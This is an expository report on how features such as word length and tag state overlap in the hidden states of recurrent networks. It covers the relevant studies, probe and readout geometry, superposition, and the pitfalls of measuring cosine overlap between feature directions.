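# Overlapping features in the hidden state of recurrent networks: causes, measurement and separation

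## Recurrent hidden states and the features found in them

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. Anything the network can use about earlier items has to pass through this vector. In networks that process text, researchers have found that the hidden state carries properties of the text that a person can name, such as the length of the current line so far or whether a quotation is still open. Two of these properties may lie along nearly the same direction of the vector. Reading or changing one then disturbs the other, which makes it harder to explain what the network computes or to correct one part of its behaviour.

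### Reading one character at a time

Much of the research on this question uses character-level language models, which are networks trained to predict the next character of a text. The input at step t is a vector x_t with one entry for each character in the alphabet: 1 for the current character, 0 for all the others. The simplest recurrent network combines this input with the previous hidden state:

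h_t = f(W h_(t−1) + U x_t)

W and U are weight matrices. Training sets their values, which then stay the same at every step. The function f, usually tanh, is applied to each entry separately. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A third matrix turns h_t into a score for each possible next character, and training adjusts all three matrices to raise the score of the character that actually came next.

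*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) uses the word "hello" to illustrate the purpose of recurrence. The right prediction after the first "l" is another "l", but after the second it is "o". The input is the same both times, so the difference can only come from the previous hidden state, h_(t−1).

Networks this simple are hard to train over long stretches of text, because the error signal that training sends back through the steps tends to shrink to nothing or to explode. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, addresses the shrinking with a second vector, the cell state, and three gates. In words:

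new cell state = forget gate × old cell state + input gate × candidate

new hidden state = output gate × tanh(new cell state)

Each gate has one value between 0 and 1 for every cell, which the network recomputes at each step from the current character and the previous hidden state. A forget gate value of 1 keeps the cell's content, and a value of 0 erases it. The input gate sets how much of the candidate, a proposed new value, enters the cell, and the output gate sets how much of the cell's content passes to the hidden state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell state. Its new hidden state is (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate, where z is a gate, and a second gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate.

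An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, the cell state and the hidden state. Studies differ in which one they examine, and this sometimes matters because tanh nonlinearly transforms the values that pass from the cell state to the hidden state.

### Features, directions and probes

A feature, in what follows, is a property of the input so far that a person can name and that the hidden state carries. Its encoding direction is the direction in which the hidden state moves when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. If n and s are the values of two features, the simplest picture is

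h ≈ h_0 + n a + s b

where a and b are the two encoding directions and h_0 is a baseline. Real hidden states follow this only roughly.

A readout direction r is a list of weights, one for each entry of the hidden state h, used to estimate a feature. The estimate is r · h plus a constant. The matrices that act on h contain the network's own readout directions. A researcher can also fit one by training a probe, a simple model that predicts the feature from the hidden state. To do this, the researcher runs the network over a text, records the hidden state at every character, labels each state with the true value of the feature, fits the weights on part of the data and tests them on the rest. The readout direction that works best may differ from the encoding direction, because it also has to limit interference from everything else that changes the hidden state.

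A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes probes as only indirect evidence about mechanism.

### Word length and tag state

The running example in this report uses two features, word length and tag state. Word length is the number of characters since the current word began. Tag state is 1 if the current character is inside a markup tag, such as an HTML or XML tag, and 0 otherwise. No published study seems to have measured both features in the same network, so the numbers given for them are made up for illustration unless a source is named.

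The two ask for different machinery. Word length needs a counter that goes up by one at each letter and returns to zero at a word boundary. Tag state needs a switch that an opening angle bracket sets and a closing one clears. Take the line `<em>old</em> map`, in which the HTML tag "em" marks the word "old" for emphasis:

| Character | `<` | `e` | `m` | `>` | `o` | `l` | `d` | `<` | `/` | `e` | `m` | `>` | space | `m` | `a` | `p` |
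|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tag state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first opening bracket turns the switch on. The letters of "em" raise the counter to 2 while the switch stays on, and the closing bracket returns both to zero. "Old" raises the counter to 3 with the switch off. The next opening bracket turns the switch on and resets the counter from 3 to 0, since an angle bracket is also a word boundary. The slash changes neither feature, "em" raises the counter to 2 again, and the closing bracket returns both to zero. The space leaves both at zero, and "map" raises the counter to 3.

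The letter m occurs three times in the table, twice with word length 2 and tag state 1, and once with word length 1 and tag state 0. The input x_t is identical in all three places, so the network can distinguish them only by its hidden state. One comparison is not enough to find an encoding direction. The l of "old" and the m of "em" share a word length and differ in tag state, but they are also different letters with different histories, and the difference between their hidden states reflects all of these differences. A researcher therefore has to average over many matched pairs.

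Someone could build both features into an LSTM by hand, with one cell each. For the counter, every letter sets the forget and input gates to 1 and the candidate to 0.1, and every other character sets both gates to 0. The cell then holds 0.3 at the end of "old". For the switch, an opening bracket writes a 1, a closing bracket erases it, and all other characters leave the forget gate at 1 and the input gate at 0. (Real gates only approach 0 and 1.) With the output gate fully open, the hidden state is the tanh of the cell's value, so although each letter adds the same amount to the counter cell, the first letter of a word raises the hidden state by about 0.10 and the tenth by only about 0.05.

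*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) shows that, with finite-precision numbers, LSTMs can count without limit, and so can simple recurrent networks whose f replaces negative values with zero (the ReLU function). GRUs and simple networks with a squashing f cannot. This matters less for word length, because English words seldom exceed twenty letters and a network with finitely many states can count to twenty.

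Trained networks learn counters and switches without being designed to have them. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019), LSTMs trained to recognise strings of correctly matched brackets also had some units that counted the length of the whole input. *LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for plotting hidden states, trained an LSTM on strings with parentheses nested up to four deep and found that the states changed mostly at the parentheses. Tracking whether the text is inside an HTML tag is easier, since elements nest but angle brackets do not. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), an LSTM trained on raw Wikipedia files produced text with correctly nested XML tags. Its state must have held some record of open tags, though the output alone cannot show where.

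### Single cells that people could read

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained character-level networks on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters with almost no markup) and on the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million characters). To see what individual cells recorded, they coloured text by the activity of one LSTM cell at a time. One cell acted as a line-length counter, starting high at the beginning of each line and decaying slowly until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or in the parentheses after an "if", and one grew more active with the depth of indentation.

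In one example, the quotation cell held its value for about 230 characters, although training had backpropagated errors over at most 100. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that the network learns such cells from short quotations and that they then generalize to longer ones. They also found cells whose forget gates stayed above 0.9 almost all the time, so these cells added up their inputs like counters.

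In the 2016 workshop version of the paper, Karpathy and colleagues compared their LSTM with a statistical model that uses only the last 20 characters. The LSTM was distinctly better at predicting line breaks in *War and Peace*, which come about every 70 characters. It was also better at predicting closing braces in the kernel code, and its advantage grew with the distance from the opening brace up to about 60 characters, then levelled off. These results fit the idea that the network relies on the counter and the switches, but they don't prove it, because nobody removed those cells to see what happened.

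In his blog post, Karpathy estimates that about 5% of cells were readable and says that a large portion of the rest do nothing interpretable. The post also describes the published features most similar to tag state, found in an LSTM trained on Wikipedia's source text, where double square brackets enclose links. One neuron was active inside these brackets and quiet outside them. Another changed roughly linearly from the opening brackets to the closing ones, so it indicated the position within the link. This second neuron comes close to combining the two running features in one unit, because it keeps a count across a span of markup. Karpathy calls these readings "slightly hand-wavy", since most of the hidden state is spread over many units.

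The closest result to a word-length feature is in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018). Kementchedjhieva and Lopez trained an LSTM with 256 units on 7 million characters of Wikipedia and could make out a pattern by eye in about 40 units (16%). One of these, which they call the word unit, peaked at the ends of words, and also at the end of "it" inside "its" and of "according" inside "accordingly". Its activity barely correlated (0.08) with the probability the network gave to a following space, so they read it as a signal that a familiar string is complete. A unit like this detects the boundaries at which a word-length counter would reset, but it does not count length itself. Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, removed spaces from the training text and found that character-level networks still tracked word boundaries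 to some extent.

I am wary of both percentages, 5 and 16, because they depend on who examines the units and what they examine. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez looked at the five inputs that activated each unit most strongly, and a unit can appear to respond to a single feature on those inputs while varying with something else on the rest.

### Number and syntax units

Lakretz and colleagues tested an existing word-level LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. They measured whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy". The network has to carry the subject's number (singular or plural) past a noun that may have the other number. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the test.

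Removing either of two units had an unusually large effect on subject-verb agreement. Without the first, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between subject and verb fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, about chance. Without the second, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun in between fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. The first unit mattered only for plural subjects and the second only for singular ones, and neither made much difference when subject and verb were close together.

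So the network had to rely on something else for the easy sentences. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on all the units except the two long-range ones. The probe could still decode the subject's number for several words, until the second noun arrived. After that it was reliably wrong, because the remaining units now carried the number of the latest noun. Ten of these short-range units were clearly linked to the verb forms, and removing all ten hurt performance on the easy sentences more than removing ten random units did. Grammatical number was thus encoded in two individual units and, less durably, across many others. When the whole network chose the wrong verb, the two long-range units were almost always right. Lakretz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that interference from the short-range units may have caused these errors.

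They also searched for units that track sentence structure, by probing for the number of grammatical phrases open at each word. That number tends to rise with the word's position in the sentence, so they picked test words that covered all combinations of the two. Otherwise a probe could have scored well using position alone. One of the units they found stayed active from subject to verb, and its activity dropped straight afterwards. Its connections to the two number units were exceptionally strong. While active, it pushed their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so that they kept their stored values and the noun between subject and verb did not overwrite them. The main findings held up in networks trained from other random starting points.

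### Recurrent networks in use again

Transformers displaced LSTMs in most language work, but recurrent models have returned. State-space models such as Mamba, and other recurrent designs such as RWKV, carry a state of fixed size through the text. Part of their appeal is that this state takes no more memory as the text gets longer, whereas a standard transformer stores something for every earlier word. The fixed size also means that all the features have to share the same limited number of dimensions.

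AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks released by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how hard such states are to explain even at toy scale. The best-studied family consists of recurrent networks that receive a sequence of numbers and have to give the position of the second largest. ARC requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from the weights. One of its two tests is whether this estimate is as good as one obtained by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of compute. ARC's explanation of a network with 4 hidden units and 32 parameters more or less meets this standard, but its explanation of the next network it worked on seriously, which has 16 hidden units, 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%, does not. ARC could give an approximate account of five of the units in this larger network. Most of the other eleven had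 too many strong connections to analyze in the same way.

In a comment under ARC's post, a reader who took up the challenge reported that this network runs two computations in one small subspace of its hidden state. A large pattern encodes position, and a correction about a quarter of its size marks whether the largest number came before or after the second largest. The correction's main axis pointed in nearly the same direction as one axis of the large pattern (cosine 0.92, where 1 is identical), but the two patterns were almost uncorrelated across positions (0.04). Nobody appears to have checked the result independently, and when another commenter asked for an accuracy estimate based on it, the reader was still working on one.

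## Four ways two features can be mixed together

Researchers use the word "entanglement" for several different problems. *ICON decomposition* (2026), on detecting the shortcuts that neural networks rely on, uses it for concepts that occur together in the data, so that an estimate for one includes part of the other. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses it for features whose directions are not orthogonal. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) also applies it to outputs, where an edit aimed at one concept changes another as well.

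Overlap is a geometric relation between two encoding directions that are not orthogonal. It is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for orthogonal directions and 1 for identical ones. Entanglement is functional, meaning that a readout or edit aimed at one feature also picks up or changes another. Interference is the error that one feature adds to the readout of another. Entanglement can occur without overlap. In the experiments in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, most pairs of features occupied separate subspaces, yet editing one feature often affected other concepts in the output.

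A hidden state with only two neurons is enough to show how features can mix. Let L be word length and T tag state, with encoding directions u and v, and leave out the baseline:

h = L·u + T·v

A tanh network would have to scale down the made-up numbers below, but this would not change the angles.

| Situation | u (word length) | v (tag state) | Cosine | h for length 3 inside a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
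| Correlated in the text only | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (3, 1) |
| Shared neurons | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, −1)/√2 | 0 | (2.83, 1.41) |
| Overlapping directions | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (3.8, 0.6) |
| One line | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1 | (3.5, 0) |

Two features can be mixed in more than one of these ways at once. For example, word length and tag state could be correlated in the text and also have overlapping directions.

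### Correlated in the text, orthogonal in the network

Suppose the first neuron holds word length and the second holds tag state, so each feature can be read exactly from one neuron. The two features can still be correlated in the text, because tag names such as "em" and "p" are short. For example, the average word length might be 2 inside tags and 4 outside.

A common way to estimate the tag direction is to subtract the average hidden state outside tags from the average inside. This gives (2, 1) − (4, 0) = (−2, 1), but the true encoding direction is (0, 1). The estimate has a cosine of −0.89 with the word-length direction, so a researcher who trusted it would report a strong overlap between two orthogonal directions. Adding the estimate to the hidden state would turn the tag state on but also reduce the encoded word length by two characters.

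*ICON decomposition* describes a similar result by Erogullari and colleagues on CelebA, a set of photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The directions they fitted for "beard" and "necktie" were nearly the same, and pushing an image generator along the necktie direction also produced facial hair. The network may store the two concepts along nearby directions, or the correlation in the photographs may have made the estimates more similar, and this result alone does not show which. In the word-length example, comparing characters with the same word length inside and outside tags would show which, because the difference would then be (0, 1).

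Correlation can make a missing feature seem present. If the network stored only word length, a probe for tag state would still do better than guessing, because short words are inside tags more often than long words are.

### Shared neurons, orthogonal directions

Rotating both encoding directions by 45 degrees makes the first neuron hold (L + T)/√2 and the second hold (L − T)/√2. Each is now a mixed neuron, meaning its activity depends on more than one feature. (Many papers call such neurons polysemantic when the features are unrelated.) The directions are still orthogonal, so reading along u gives exactly L and reading along v gives exactly T.

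Removing a single neuron can damage two features even when their directions are orthogonal. For a word length of 3 inside a tag, the hidden state is about (2.83, 1.41). Setting the first neuron to zero leaves (0, 1.41), from which the same readouts give a length of 1 and a tag state of −1, both of which are wrong. So when single-unit experiments like those of Lakretz and colleagues find that removing one unit damages two features, this shows that the features share that unit, but their directions may still be orthogonal.

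Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same rotation to show that whether a neuron is mixed depends on the choice of axes, whereas the angle between two directions does not. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain when to expect features to line up with neurons. In a word embedding, one can multiply the vectors by any invertible matrix and undo this in the next layer's weights without changing the model's behaviour, so nothing distinguishes the individual neurons from other directions. A function such as tanh does distinguish them, because it acts on each neuron separately. This may encourage features to line up with neurons, but does not guarantee it.

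### Overlapping directions

In the next example the encoding directions really do overlap. Let u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6), which are 37 degrees apart, so that

h = (L + 0.8T, 0.6T)

Reading along u gives L + 0.8T. The third letter of a word reads as 3 outside a tag and 3.8 inside, so being in a tag looks like extra length. Reading tag state along v works even worse, because it gives 0.8L + T and word length is often well above 1. The third letter of an ordinary word reads as 2.4, while the opening bracket of a tag, where L is 0, reads as 1, so no threshold on this readout can separate tags from ordinary text.

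The hidden state still contains both values. The second neuron depends only on tag state, so dividing it by 0.6 gives T. Subtracting 0.8T from the first neuron then gives L. Together these steps amount to the readout direction

r = (1, −4/3)

which recovers L exactly. It is orthogonal to v, since 0.8 − (4/3)(0.6) = 0. A readout direction that responds to one feature and is orthogonal to the encoding direction of the other is an isolating readout. The isolating readout for tag state is (0, 5/3). For two encoding directions of length 1 with cosine c, the shortest isolating readout for the first feature is (u − c·v)/(1 − c²).

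*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates the same idea with the features "cat" and "happy". Their encoding directions overlap, but their readouts recover both features perfectly because each readout is orthogonal to the other feature's encoding direction.

They also prove that all the encoding directions can nearly coincide, and all the readouts can too, while each readout still recovers its own feature with a small error, provided that few features are active at once. The construction starts with many nearly orthogonal vectors, one per feature, and uses each as both the encoding direction and the readout for its feature. It then adds one long vector to every encoding direction and a different long vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every readout. Each readout still works because the added vectors contribute almost nothing to the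 products of readouts with encoding directions.

#### The cost in noise

An isolating readout usually amplifies noise. Suppose each neuron carries independent noise with variance σ². A readout's noise variance is then σ² times the squared length of the readout direction. Reading along u, which has length 1, gives a noise variance of σ². The isolating readout (1, −4/3) has a squared length of 1 + 16/9, or about 2.78, so its noise variance is about 2.78σ².

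The noise variance rises by a factor of 1/(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between u and v. Only the part of u that is orthogonal to v can distinguish word length from tag state. At a cosine of 0.8, that part has length 0.6, and the readout has to scale it up. The factor is 1.33 at a cosine of 0.5, 2.8 at 0.8, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. Garg and colleagues show that their extreme arrangements need long vectors. If all encoding directions and readouts have length close to 1 and the errors are small, different features must have nearly orthogonal encoding directions.

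Whether an isolating readout is better than reading along u therefore depends on the noise. Suppose half of all characters are inside tags, and a researcher who reads along u subtracts a constant to correct the average error. The mean squared error is then 0.16 + σ², where the 0.16 comes from interference, compared with 2.78σ² for the isolating readout. The two errors are equal when σ is 0.3, and the isolating readout is better only when σ is lower than that.

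A compromise between reading along u and using the isolating readout has a lower mean squared error than either. If σ is 0.3, word length has a variance of 4 and the two features are independent, the best linear readout is about (0.96, −0.64). Its error is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for each of the other two.

Communications engineers face the same trade-off when several users transmit at once with overlapping signals. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes two solutions. Lupas and Verdú's detector removes all interference from other users but amplifies the noise, while Madhow and Honig's receiver minimizes the mean squared error by balancing interference against noise. Lupas and Verdú's detector works no matter how strongly the other users transmit. Likewise, without noise, (1, −4/3) would recover word length exactly even if being inside a tag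 moved the hidden state ten times as far.

#### What an edit changes

Suppose a researcher wants to change the tag state by adding a multiple of v to the hidden state. The table shows how each readout changes under this edit and under an edit along (0, 0.6), the part of v orthogonal to u.

| Readout | Value before the edit | Effect of adding k·v | Effect of adding k·(0, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along u | L + 0.8T | +0.8k | 0 |
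| Isolating, word length | L | 0 | −0.8k |
| Along v | 0.8L + T | +k | +0.36k |
| Isolating, tag state | T | +k | +k |

Adding v once changes the tag state from 0 to 1. The effect on word length depends on how the network's later weights read length. If they read it along u, the word appears 0.8 characters longer. If they use the isolating readout, its length stays the same. Making the edit orthogonal to u reverses this, so that length stays the same when read along u but changes under the isolating readout. A researcher therefore cannot tell which edit is safer from the cosine between u and v alone.

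A direction that reads a feature well can still be a poor direction for editing it. Adding 0.36 times (1, −4/3) to the hidden state raises the isolating readout for word length by 1 but also lowers the one for tag state by 0.8, whereas moving along u changes only L.

This matters because many probes learn a direction that is good for reading a feature. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains that logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a probe to a yes-or-no feature, tilts away from an overlapping second feature to reduce interference. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes this geometry as a shear. In the running example, the boundary between tag and non-tag characters runs parallel to u, so the direction perpendicular to it is (0, 1), which differs from the encoding direction v. The difference between the two class averages gives v if word length has the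 same average inside and outside tags.

*The Geometry of Truth* compared the two kinds of direction in LLaMA-2 language models. It fitted both to true and false statements about cities, then added each to the hidden states for false statements about the meanings of Spanish words. A score of 0 meant that the model's answers did not change, and 1 meant that it labelled the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference between averages scored 0.77, although the two kinds of probe classified the statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were close, at 0.55 and 0.58. The experiment shows that a direction can classify statements well but have little effect on the model's answers when added to the hidden states. It did not test whether an overlapping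 feature was the reason.

### Two features on one line

If u = (1, 0) and v = (0.5, 0), the second neuron carries nothing and the first holds

h = L + 0.5T

No linear readout can separate the features, because it can only multiply this sum by a constant, so being inside a tag always counts as half a letter. No isolating readout exists either, since any direction orthogonal to v is also orthogonal to u.

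Word lengths are whole numbers, however, so the fractional part of h gives the tag state. At the third letter of a word, h is 3 outside a tag and 3.5 inside. If word length again has a variance of 4 and half of all characters are inside tags, a linear probe would explain less than 2% of the variance in tag state, even though the fractional part of h recovers it perfectly. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a low score from a linear probe does not show that a feature is absent.

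The trick depends on the exact values. Noise larger than 0.25 can push a reading closer to the wrong value. If being inside a tag counted as a whole letter, so that h = L + T, the third letter outside a tag and the second letter inside one would both give h = 3, and no readout could distinguish them.

Elhage and colleagues describe a general way to pack two numbers x and y, both between 0 and 1, into one. The method multiplies x by a whole number Z, rounds the result down, adds y and divides by Z. With Z = 10, the numbers 0.7 and 0.4 become 0.74. They doubt that networks use such codes widely, because the sharp steps are hard to learn and a network would have to unpack the numbers before most of its computation could use them. They estimate that packing and unpacking would take about 36 neurons before the method beat linear compression. They did not consider recurrent states that have to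 last for many steps, where saving space might matter more.

Two yes-or-no features can also share a line by pointing in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues give the example h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 0 or 1, so h is positive when only the first feature is on and negative when only the second is. This fails only when both are on, because h is then 0, as it is when both are off. If each feature is on for 1% of characters, independently of the other, both are on for one in 10,000 characters. A readout that sets negative values to zero explains about 99% of the variance of each feature, whereas a linear readout can explain only half.

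### Why two overlapping features do not prove superposition

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so some encoding directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues say that a linear representation has superposition if WᵀW is not invertible, where the columns of W are the encoding directions. For the directions with cosine 0.8, WᵀW has the rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Its determinant is 0.36, so it is invertible and there is no superposition. For the two features on one line, the determinant is 0 because they share a single dimension, so there is superposition.

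Suppose the same two neurons also store a third feature, whether a quotation is open, along a direction that is not parallel to v. A linear readout that isolates word length would have to be orthogonal to the directions of both other features, and in two dimensions only the zero vector is. No linear readout can therefore recover word length exactly for every combination of the three features.

A nonlinear readout may still work on some inputs. Shi and colleagues place three encoding directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If the features are never negative and only one is active, reading along the active feature's direction gives its correct value, and reading along the other two gives negative values, which a ReLU turns into zeros. But if all three are equally active, their contributions cancel, and the hidden state is the same as when none is active. The number of features a network can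 store this way depends on how many are active together.

Two overlapping features are not enough to prove superposition. A hidden state with 256 neurons could store word length and tag state in directions with a cosine of 0.8 and have 254 dimensions left for other features. The overlap would then need another explanation, such as a correlation between the two features in the training text. To show superposition, a researcher has to find more recoverable features than dimensions. Mixed neurons do not prove it either, because, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out, they also occur when a network has no more features than dimensions but stores them along axes rotated away from the individual neurons.

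Some papers define superposition differently. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) consider networks with more features than dimensions. They call any set of those features superposed if each overlaps at least one other and a single decoder can recover them all accurately. Shi and colleagues adopt this definition but note that such a set can contain fewer features than there are dimensions, so they also count the recoverable features per dimension. A count above 1 is superposition in the stricter sense.

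### Lost information and misread information

Information about the features is lost only if different combinations of their values produce the same hidden state, or states so close together that noise hides the difference. Without noise, nothing is lost when the features are merely correlated in the text, share neurons along orthogonal directions, or overlap at a cosine of 0.8, because each combination of word length and tag state still has its own hidden state. A researcher can still misread that state by comparing words of different lengths, examining one neuron at a time, or reading along an encoding direction that overlaps another. When both features lie on a single line, information is lost if two combinations give the same value, as happens with L + T but not with L + 0.5T.

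With noise, the distance between hidden states matters too. When the two feature directions have a cosine of 0.8, the hidden states for the third letter of a word outside a tag and the second letter of a word inside one are 0.63 apart. At a cosine of 0.99 they are only 0.14 apart, and moderate noise would make them impossible to distinguish reliably. The values of L + 0.5T are always at least 0.5 apart, so putting both features on one line in this way withstands noise better than giving them separate but nearly parallel directions. However, only a nonlinear readout can recover both features from that line.

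## Measuring overlap

The cosine of 0.8 in the running example is exact because both encoding directions are known. In a trained network, a researcher has to estimate these directions from recorded hidden states. Common estimation methods can show an overlap where there is none, hide a real one or reverse its sign.

### The cosine between two directions

The cosine between encoding directions u and v is u·v / (|u||v|). Its square is the share of v's squared length that lies along u, which is 64% at a cosine of 0.8. If one direction encodes being inside a tag and the other encodes word length, entering a tag moves the hidden state towards longer words when the cosine is positive and towards shorter words when it is negative.

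The cosine does not measure how far each feature moves the hidden state. If v were ten times as long, reading word length along u would be off by 8 letters inside tags instead of 0.8, but the cosine would be the same. The cosine also depends on the scale of each neuron. Multiplying the second neuron by 10 turns v into (0.8, 6) and lowers the cosine to 0.13, although the network would behave exactly as before if the weights applied to this neuron were ten times smaller. Dividing each neuron by its standard deviation, a common first step, also rescales the neurons and can change the cosine. The hidden states of tanh networks, LSTMs and GRUs all lie between −1 and 1, so their raw values are a sensible default, but an LSTM's cell state is not limited to this range.

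### Encoding directions and probe weights

The cosine between two probes' weights is an unreliable measure of how much two features overlap, because the direction that best reads out a feature can differ from the direction that encodes it. Neuroscientists confused the two directions when they trained classifiers on recordings from many channels and took the weights as a map of where the signal was. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain the problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their simplest example, one channel records a signal plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best readout direction is (1, −1). The encoding direction is (1, 0) because the second channel contains no signal, even though its readout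 weight is as large as the first channel's.

In another of their examples, the averages of two classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second alone.

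For the running pair, the isolating readouts are (1, −4/3) for word length and (0, 5/3) for tag state. Their cosine is −0.8, while the encoding directions have a cosine of +0.8. The sign always flips when there are only two features, because each isolating readout must be perpendicular to the other feature's encoding direction. A researcher who trained two accurate probes and compared their weights would conclude that tags push the hidden state towards shorter words, when they actually push it towards longer ones.

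With a third feature, the cosine between two readouts may differ even in size from the cosine between their encoding directions. Suppose u and v are orthogonal, but each has a cosine of 0.5 with a third encoding direction. The shortest isolating readouts for the first two features then have a cosine of 0.33, since both must be orthogonal to the third direction.

Haufe and colleagues give a formula that converts readout directions into encoding directions:

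A = Σ_h W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

The columns of W are the readout directions, and the columns of A are the encoding directions. Σ_h and Σ_ŝ are the covariance matrices of the hidden state and the probes' outputs. If there are as many independent readouts as neurons, A is the inverse of W's transpose. In the two-neuron example, this converts the readout directions (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) back into the encoding directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6).

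A shortcut is to take one feature at a time and compute the covariance of each neuron with the output of that feature's probe. If the probe was fitted by least squares, the label can be used instead of the output. With several features, the shortcut agrees with the full formula only if the probes' outputs are uncorrelated.

### When the labels are correlated

The shortcut goes wrong for correlated features in the same way as the difference between averages did in the earlier example with short tag names. Suppose a network stores two features along orthogonal unit vectors u and v. The researcher has rescaled both features to mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation in the text is 0.5.

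The covariance of the hidden state with the first feature is u + 0.5v, because when the first feature rises by 1, the second rises by 0.5 on average and moves the state along v. The covariance with the second feature is 0.5u + v. These two estimates have a dot product of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and a squared length of 1.25 each. Their cosine is therefore 1/1.25 = 0.8, the same as for the overlapping pair, even though these two features are orthogonal.

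For a correlation of ρ, the false cosine is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²). Even a correlation of 0.2 gives a cosine of 0.38.

A negative correlation, which is more likely for word length and tag state, gives a negative false cosine that can cancel a real overlap. If the true cosine is 0.8 and the correlation is −0.5, the two estimates are u − 0.5v and v − 0.5u. Their dot product is 0, so the researcher would report that the features are orthogonal.

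Joint regression removes the error. The researcher fits each neuron's activity to both features at once, so that the coefficient for word length describes the change in activity at a fixed tag state, as the definition of an encoding direction requires. In the example with orthogonal directions, this amounts to combining the two estimates:

4/3 (u + 0.5v) − 2/3 (0.5u + v) = u

Multiplying by Σ_ŝ⁻¹ in Haufe and colleagues' formula makes the same correction when the researcher converts both probes together.

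Instead of joint regression, the researcher can use balanced sampling, picking equal numbers of characters inside and outside tags at every word length. This brings the correlation to zero, so the researcher can fit each feature alone, but it discards data. Joint regression keeps all the data, although a correlation of 0.5 raises the variance of its estimates by a third compared with uncorrelated features. Both methods need word lengths that occur both inside and outside tags, and neither corrects for an unlabelled third feature that is correlated with the first two.

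### What counts as a large cosine

Two random directions in n dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. In 128 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.09, so roughly 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.17 and 0.17, and a cosine of 0.4 would seem far larger than expected by chance.

This comparison assumes that the hidden state uses all 128 dimensions equally, but in trained networks it seldom does. In *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks to classify texts. In a GRU trained on an artificial language with three classes, two dimensions contained more than 97% of the variance of the hidden states. The states filled out a triangle, with one corner for each class. In networks trained on news articles in three classes, the states formed a similar but less regular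 triangle. Two dimensions are enough for these tasks because the network only has to store how the evidence for the three classes compares. A network that predicts characters has to store more and presumably uses more dimensions.

If a hidden state varies equally along two dimensions and no others, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.71. About 41% of random pairs then have a cosine above 0.8 or below −0.8.

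The participation ratio gives an effective number of dimensions. If λ_1, λ_2 and so on are the variances along the principal components (the orthogonal directions that capture the most variance, in order), it is

(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

The participation ratio equals n when all n variances are the same and 1 when a single component has all the variance. The cosine between two random directions drawn with the hidden state's covariance has a standard deviation of roughly one divided by the square root of this ratio. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, a study of how the brain prepares movements, reports ratios of about 4 to 8 for activity in monkeys' motor cortex and in a network model of it. At those ratios, the standard deviation would be between 0.35 and 0.5, so a cosine of 0.4 between random directions would be ordinary.

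Matching the covariance has a drawback, because word length and tag state cause part of that covariance. If word length caused most of the variance, many random directions would lie close to u, and a real overlap between u and v would be hard to tell from chance.

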